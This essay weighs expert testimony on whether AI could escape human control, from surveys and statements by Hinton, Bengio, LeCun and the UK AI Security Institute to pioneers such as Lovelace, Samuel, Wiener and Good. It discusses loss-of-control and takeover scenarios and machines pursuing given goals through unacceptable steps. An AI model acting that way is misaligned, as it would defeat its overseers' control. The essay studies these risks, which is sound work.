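Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. All three know modern AI well, but they disagree about whether it is dangerous, so that knowledge isn't enough to settle the question. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

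LeCun thought that language models were much less intelligent than they seemed, and that human-level AI would need a different design. By late 2026 the first claim had become harder to rely on. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, says that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do in the near future.

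The other part does not depend on what present systems can do. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave our ancestors both, they said, but a machine can be intelligent without the drive to dominate. This is a good answer to Turing, who never explained why cleverer machines would take control, and to Wiener's Greek slaves. It is a weaker answer to Wiener's main argument, in which the machine does harm by pursuing the purpose it was given, without any desire to dominate. LeCun has proposed building objectives and guardrails into machines so that they can do nothing else, but Wiener would presumably have objected that someone still has to write the objectives.

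The disagreement extends well beyond three people. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Excluding the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

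Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected that wording the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People who dislike the question may also decline to answer it, which would leave too many respondents who take it seriously.

Half of these researchers gave 5 per cent or more, and about half of the researchers Michie surveyed in 1972 considered the risk of a takeover more than negligible. If Michie's respondents took "negligible" to mean less than 5 per cent, the field is still about evenly divided after fifty years, even though it has replaced nearly all its methods. Nobody knows what they meant by the word, so the match may be a coincidence.

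University College London ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 respondents, in the summer of 2024. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. This need not contradict the earlier result, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent when asked but rarely think about it. The London survey covered topics including researchers' values and their hopes for the technology, so it is a better guide to what they think about than to what they think is probable.

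Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So the 4,260 researchers had not seen the AI of 2026 either. The objection to Turing applies to them too, though much less strongly, and it will apply to any survey that takes a year or two to publish while AI changes this fast.

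A newer survey suggests more worry. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, someone could favour this because of unemployment or cyberattacks without expecting machines to escape control. Academic researchers may also say less than they think. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes an October 2026 meeting at which academics were more averse to speculation than the safety researchers present, a habit the field acquired after early promises, including those of Good and Simon, damaged its reputation.

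Employees of AI companies have been more outspoken. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures, describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and the company's current chief scientist are among those who signed it. In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, went further and described a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

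These people have inside knowledge of current systems, including some that the public has not used. But the list does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed, and 1,171 people who work at the same few companies provide far fewer than 1,171 independent opinions.

AI systems' answers are even weaker evidence. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10 per cent, with nine-tenths of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their answers varied much less than the human researchers' did. Kauk thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. That data presumably also contains plenty of Turing's and Good's writing, so a campaigner who cites the pioneers, the polls and a chatbot may be counting the same body of opinion three times.

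### The letter from the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI systems. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave its view in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), and Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute remained "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute's opinion that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

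This is probably the most useful testimony, because the institute examines the systems it writes about and doesn't sell them. It does have an interest, since it benefits when ministers believe that AI needs testing. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI and for cyber defences. But the institute stresses how uncertain it is, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to win funding.

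The letter's conclusion is cautious. It uses the word "could" rather than giving a probability, and the harm it describes need not be catastrophic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) noted that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and the letter does not claim that they now agree.

It also covers much of the same ground as Good's paper. The institute wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute could observe what the companies were doing, whereas Good had reached this possibility in 1965 by reasoning from a definition.

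Direct evidence of this kind partly replaces the pioneers' opinions, as the thermometer replaced the nurse's. Because the evidence about AI is much harder to read than a thermometer, their opinions still have some value, but less than when nobody had anything better.

Suppose a reader starts at 10 per cent and gives the institute's letter a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises his estimate to 18 per cent. Turing's opinion alone might have had a ratio of 1.5. But the letter's authors know the pioneers' arguments and much else, so once the reader has the letter, a ratio of 1.05 for Turing's opinion might be more reasonable. That would raise his estimate by less than one percentage point.

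The old testimony still has one advantage, since nobody can dismiss statements from 1951 or 1960 as marketing by today's AI companies or a product of the current fashion for AI. This shows that people can come to the worry without those motives, but not that the people who hold it now did so. Today's experts also may not have reached it independently of the pioneers. Christiano, Bengio and the institute's staff work in a field that took the phrase "intelligence explosion" from Good, and some of them may have started to worry after reading him.

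## Do the pioneers who dismissed the danger count on the other side?

People who think the fear of AI is overblown can quote pioneers too, chiefly Ada Lovelace and Arthur Samuel. If the opinions of Turing and Wiener raise the probability of AI risk, the opinions of equally qualified people who disagreed ought to lower it. How far they lower it depends on what those people denied, because someone can deny that machines think or create without having any view on whether people could control them.

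### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

In 1843 Lovelace translated an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and added seven long notes. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths. She was describing a single machine, which Babbage had designed but never finished, and she wanted to stop readers expecting too much of it.

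She also warned that people who discover they have overrated something new tend, "by a sort of natural reaction", to undervalue it. She had high hopes for the engine herself, and thought it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. The engine could also find results that nobody knew, provided people knew which operations to order. In her main example, it would calculate each number in the Bernoulli sequence from the earlier ones. So by "originate" she probably meant supplying the method, since she can't have meant producing an answer that nobody had.

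One of her remarks is closer to Wiener's worry than to the sceptics' view. She wrote that even if the mechanism never makes a mistake, "the cards may give it wrong orders", meaning the punched cards that carried the engine's program. In her day the worst result would have been a wrong table of numbers.

Turing answered what he called "Lady Lovelace's objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He partly defended her, on the grounds that she had no evidence that Babbage's engine could originate anything and no obligation to claim more for it. But the engine was a universal computer, so if any digital computer can originate things, Babbage's could too, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

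Turing then answered the stronger claims that people make in her name. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Another is that a machine can never surprise us, which he said assumes that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied people to learn enough from the results to predict what it would return for a number they had not tried. Turing could presumably have worked out any result by hand, given time, so the program shows only that a fully specified machine can baffle people who watch it from outside.

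Turing had the stronger case, but this argument was about creativity. Lovelace never discussed whether people might lose control of a machine, so she did not dismiss the danger.

### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

Lovelace's remark reached modern computing through Douglas Hartree, the physicist who later told BBC listeners that computers obey their instructions blindly. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reports that Hartree's 1949 book on calculating machines was apparently the first by a twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. Hartree had objected to the term "electronic brain" since 1946, when he wrote to *The Times* that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators, and Lovelace gave him an eminent earlier source for that view.

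Hartree was more cautious in the book than in the letter. Turing quotes him as adding that Lovelace's words did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn and "think for itself". Hartree called this possibility "a stimulating and exciting question", and said only that the machines people had built or planned so far did not seem to have the ability. Turing wrote that he thoroughly agreed.

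Hartree's reasons may not have been purely technical. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, a study of Hartree's disputes with Turing, Gonçalves mentions the charge that a fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". A year after the war, that was an understandable reason to dislike talk of mechanical brains, but it isn't evidence of what machines can do. In any case, Hartree and Turing publicly disagreed about whether computers think. A sceptic can cite Hartree to show that the computers of the 1940s lacked initiative, but Turing did not dispute that.

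### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel, the IBM engineer, did address the danger. *Science* published Wiener's warning in May 1960 and Samuel's reply, which had the word "refutation" in its title, on 16 September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer also wrote. He concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

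Some of his colleagues cheerfully accepted the second of these. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought people were no more or less determinate than computers, since genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterwards.

The main trouble with Samuel's argument is that "put in" can mean two things. In a broad sense, a programmer puts into a program everything that follows from it, including consequences he never imagined. Samuel was right in that sense, but this is no comfort, because a catastrophe could follow from a program too. In a narrower sense, a programmer puts in only what he intends or foresees. It would be reassuring if programs did nothing else, but they do, and Samuel had done more than almost anyone to show it.

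Samuel's own checkers program is the counterexample. In the abstract of his 1959 paper on it, he wrote that it could learn to outplay its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. He left the program to set its own weights and did not tell it whether a feature was good or bad for the player who had it. Even if writing the procedure that found the answers counts as putting them in, Samuel did so without knowing what they were.

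Burck writes that by 1964 the program consistently beat Samuel. Samuel explained that it used no knowledge beyond human reach, and that it won because its perfect memory and speed let it do in seconds a plodding analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, but it is an awkward reply to Wiener. Wiener worried about machines that act before anyone can check them, and a person who needs years to check an analysis cannot do it before the next move.

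Wiener's main warning, about a fast machine with the wrong purpose, does not depend on the machine having a will. Suppose Samuel had programmed his machine to value a position only by the number of pieces it still had. It would have avoided every sacrifice, including the ones that win games. It would have lost by doing exactly what Samuel programmed it to do, without any desires of its own.

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can also go wrong, because a step towards an acceptable goal may itself be unacceptable. He found them reassuring because they derive from something a human wanted, but a chauffeur told only to reach the station by noon can derive the intention to drive through red lights. A human chauffeur usually knows not to do this, but a programmer has to make sure that a machine won't.

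Samuel does have a good answer to Wiener's comparison of machines with clever Greek slaves. He states flatly that machines have no will, which at least leaves Wiener to explain where their wishes would come from.

### Why he expected people to stay on top

Samuel's better argument is in the *Fortune* article. He thought that telling a machine how to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have. People would therefore have to understand thinking better to build cleverer machines, and their control would grow with their understanding, so that, in Burck's summary, man "will necessarily be on top".

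He reached this conclusion even though he expected programs that would change their own rules, and machines that would program other machines or even design and build more powerful ones. Those are most of the elements of the intelligence explosion that Good described in a paper a year later, but the two men disagreed about what would follow.

The argument was reasonable while programmers had to write out a machine's rules in detail. It applies poorly to neural networks, because developers can train a capable one without first understanding how intelligence works. Samuel's confidence depended on an assumption about how people would build AI, and they have mostly built it another way, which weakens his testimony more than any wrong prediction about dates would.

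Samuel did see a possible exception, conceding to *Fortune* in 1964 that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. But he thought scientists knew too little about how the brain's cells connect, and he guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. Two years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) had called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and had named the study of networks imitating the brain as one of two basic approaches to it.

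Burck supported him with other people's estimate that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The article's own figures, 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, give a very different total:

(10¹⁰ × $0.05) + (10¹² × $0.01) = $10.5 billion

This is less than half of what the Apollo programme cost, and the article overstated it by a factor of roughly a hundred million. Samuel was not responsible for the article's figure, and his own odds may have been about right for a faithful copy of a brain, though a faithful copy turned out to be unnecessary.

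### His verdict in 1981

In 1981, 17 years after Wiener's death, Samuel commented on Wiener's reassuring 1952 paper. He found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. Samuel was right that computers had done good, but hardly anything had yet tested Wiener's warning about control.

In the same commentary, Samuel criticised Wiener for expecting too little of computers. Wiener had believed in 1952 that they would always be severely limited, partly because they took up so much more space than a brain. Samuel pointed to chips that were expected to hold a million circuit elements per square centimetre. He wrote that Wiener had correctly seen which tasks would be hard for computers but "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible".

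This weakens Samuel's praise for the 1952 paper as level-headed, though he does not seem to have noticed. By his own account, Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he thought the machines would stay limited. If he was wrong about the limits, he had less reason to be calm. His later alarm, which Samuel attributed to something like paranoia, may have been partly a correction.

### How sceptics quote them now

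Pessimists Archive uses Samuel to answer Wiener, and by extension the people who worry today. It compares the two camps of the 1960s with today's, and complains that people label experts who push back, such as Yann LeCun, corporate stooges. It gives Wiener's argument about slaves and then Samuel's retort that a machine is not a genie, so it matches Samuel with the argument he answers best. Its quotation from Samuel stops at "nothing comes out which has not been put in", before his exception for malfunctions and his passage on subsidiary intentions. It also omits that Samuel had written a program that taught itself to beat him, which is both his best qualification as a witness and the best evidence against the quoted claim.

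Samuel's wording varies slightly between copies. In the Pessimists Archive version he writes "Wiener to the contrary", meaning "in spite of what Wiener says". The Freethink reprint adds a comma after the name, so he seems to be addressing Wiener. Today in Science History omits the phrase. These differences don't change his meaning much, but sceptics evidently circulate fragments, as campaigners do.

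Lovelace gets more reverence. Mind Matters (2020), a website whose writers tend to doubt that machines can match human minds, repeats the description of her as "prophet of the computer age" and credits her as the first to see the potential of computers outside mathematics.

The most careful modern use of her remark is probably the "Lovelace test", which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its design and stored knowledge, and that is not the result of a hardware fault. This at least gives a criterion for originating something. Neural networks pass routinely on a loose reading, but perhaps no machine could pass on a strict one, since someone can always trace the output through the weights and call that an explanation. Either way, a pass should not make anyone feel safer, because Wiener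 was worried about machines that their own designers cannot explain.

Both sides claim some of the same people. The professor whose article Stuff reprinted counted Lovelace among the pioneers who urge caution about AI, while Proudfoot has presented Turing as a voice of calm. A pioneer's views are weak evidence for either side if both can plausibly cite them.

### The same tests for both sides

Sceptics also choose which pioneers to quote. About half of those who answered Michie's question in 1972 called the risk of a takeover negligible, so anyone looking for three dismissive computer scientists would have found them easily, whether or not the danger was real. Finding a dismissive pioneer like Samuel is therefore no more informative than finding a worried one like Wiener. Both sides can quote Shannon. A sceptic can cite his doubt that we would ever have to face the problem, and a campaigner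 can cite his 1953 remark, found by Gonçalves, that Butler's chapters on machines were "disturbingly prophetic". Samuel was at least not an outlier, since Burck describes him as close to the centre of a field whose members disagreed "widely and acrimoniously".

It also isn't clear that Lovelace, Hartree and Samuel reached their views independently. Hartree quoted Lovelace, and Samuel's slogan is close to hers. Wiener had opened his article by attacking the idea as a common assumption, so Samuel may have been defending what most educated people already believed rather than reporting what he had learned from his machines.

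Samuel worked for IBM from 1949 to 1966, and IBM had an obvious interest in the question. It gained when the public thought its computers were clever, and stood to lose if people became afraid of them. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a short biography, recounts that when Samuel was about to demonstrate the checkers program, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., said it would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline announcing that IBM experts saw no threat in electronic brains.

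Invented figures can show how much an expert's incentives matter. Suppose an expert with nothing to gain has a 20 per cent chance of publicly dismissing the danger if AI risk is real and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. His dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lowers a reader's estimate that the risk is real from 10 per cent to 7. If the corresponding chances for an IBM employee are 60 and 65 per cent, the ratio is 0.92 and the estimate falls only to 9.3 per cent.

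But Samuel held the same view in 1981, fifteen years after he left IBM. This makes it hard to believe that he was merely repeating the company line, though his salary may still have influenced him, since people do not often retract what they have published. Lovelace's warning about what Babbage's engine could not do went against her interests, because she was promoting the engine and the warning made that harder.

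Samuel had more experience with learning machines than Turing, Wiener or Good. He had built a checkers program and watched it improve for years, and in 1961 it beat a man whom the biography describes as Connecticut's checkers champion. When Wiener wrote about such programs, he was discussing other people's work. Campaigners who say Hinton deserves a hearing because he helped create modern AI should give Samuel one for the same reason. But a checkers program can't hurt anybody, so watching one did little to prepare him to judge whether people could control a dangerous machine.

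Lovelace had no working engine to observe, and Hartree's computers did not learn. Turing thought people believe there are things machines can never do because they have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that machines are necessarily like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The worried pioneers also lacked examples, since none of them had seen a machine escape control, but most of them stated their conclusions conditionally.

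Samuel predicted dates no better than his opponents did. According to Burck, he thought in 1964 that in twenty years or so businessmen might be able to talk to computers about their problems almost as they did to other employees. That became true about forty years late, an error as large as some of Simon's. If bad dates discredit Good's worry, they also discredit Samuel's confidence.

### "Cannot" and "might"

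A single counterexample would refute the claim that no machine can originate anything, but no number of obedient machines can refute the claim that machines might escape control, because a later machine may behave differently. Burck's article describes a possible counterexample to the first claim from 1956, when a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the logic treatise by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. At least one of the program's proofs was shorter and more elegant than theirs.

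This does give the worried side some support, because each "cannot" that fails removes a reason to think the danger impossible. Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent chance to the idea that machines can do only what their programmers foresaw, and puts AI risk at zero if the idea is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The reader's overall estimate of the risk is then 10 per cent. One machine that clearly does more than its programmers foresaw raises the estimate to 20 per cent. More such machines add nothing by this route, so a reader in 2026 who has long known that computers can surprise their makers gains nothing from hearing again that Lovelace's followers were wrong.

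Showing that a danger is possible also doesn't show that it is likely. Turing remarked that the pig or the rat might supersede us, and nobody can refute that either. To show that the danger from AI is likely enough to worry about, the worried side needs an argument such as Wiener's or evidence from real systems. The mistakes of people who called the danger impossible provide neither.

Many dismissals were weaker than "cannot". Michie's respondents chose the word "negligible", and Samuel wrote in 1981 that the fears were "largely" unjustified. A clever proof from 1956 does not refute an estimate that something is unlikely. People can also make a "cannot" claim impossible to refute by adding a condition that no one could ever observe a machine meeting. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing answered in his 1950 paper, said in 1949 that he would not agree that machine equals brain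 until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". However good the sonnet, Jefferson could have replied that the machine felt nothing. Samuel's slogan is just as hard to refute if "put in" covers everything that follows from a program.

The worried pioneers also sometimes claimed that something was impossible. In his 1998 notes, Good thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Rival nations would prove him wrong if they kept an ultraintelligent machine under lasting control, just as the 1956 program undermined the view that machines could originate nothing.

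A single counterexample would also disprove Samuel's claim that people will necessarily stay on top, but that counterexample would be a machine that people could no longer control. Being wrong about this might do great harm, unlike being wrong about whether computers can write music, so it makes sense to look for weaknesses in the claim before relying on it, for example by testing systems where they can do little harm. Someone who thinks the claim is probably true can still accept this reason for testing it.
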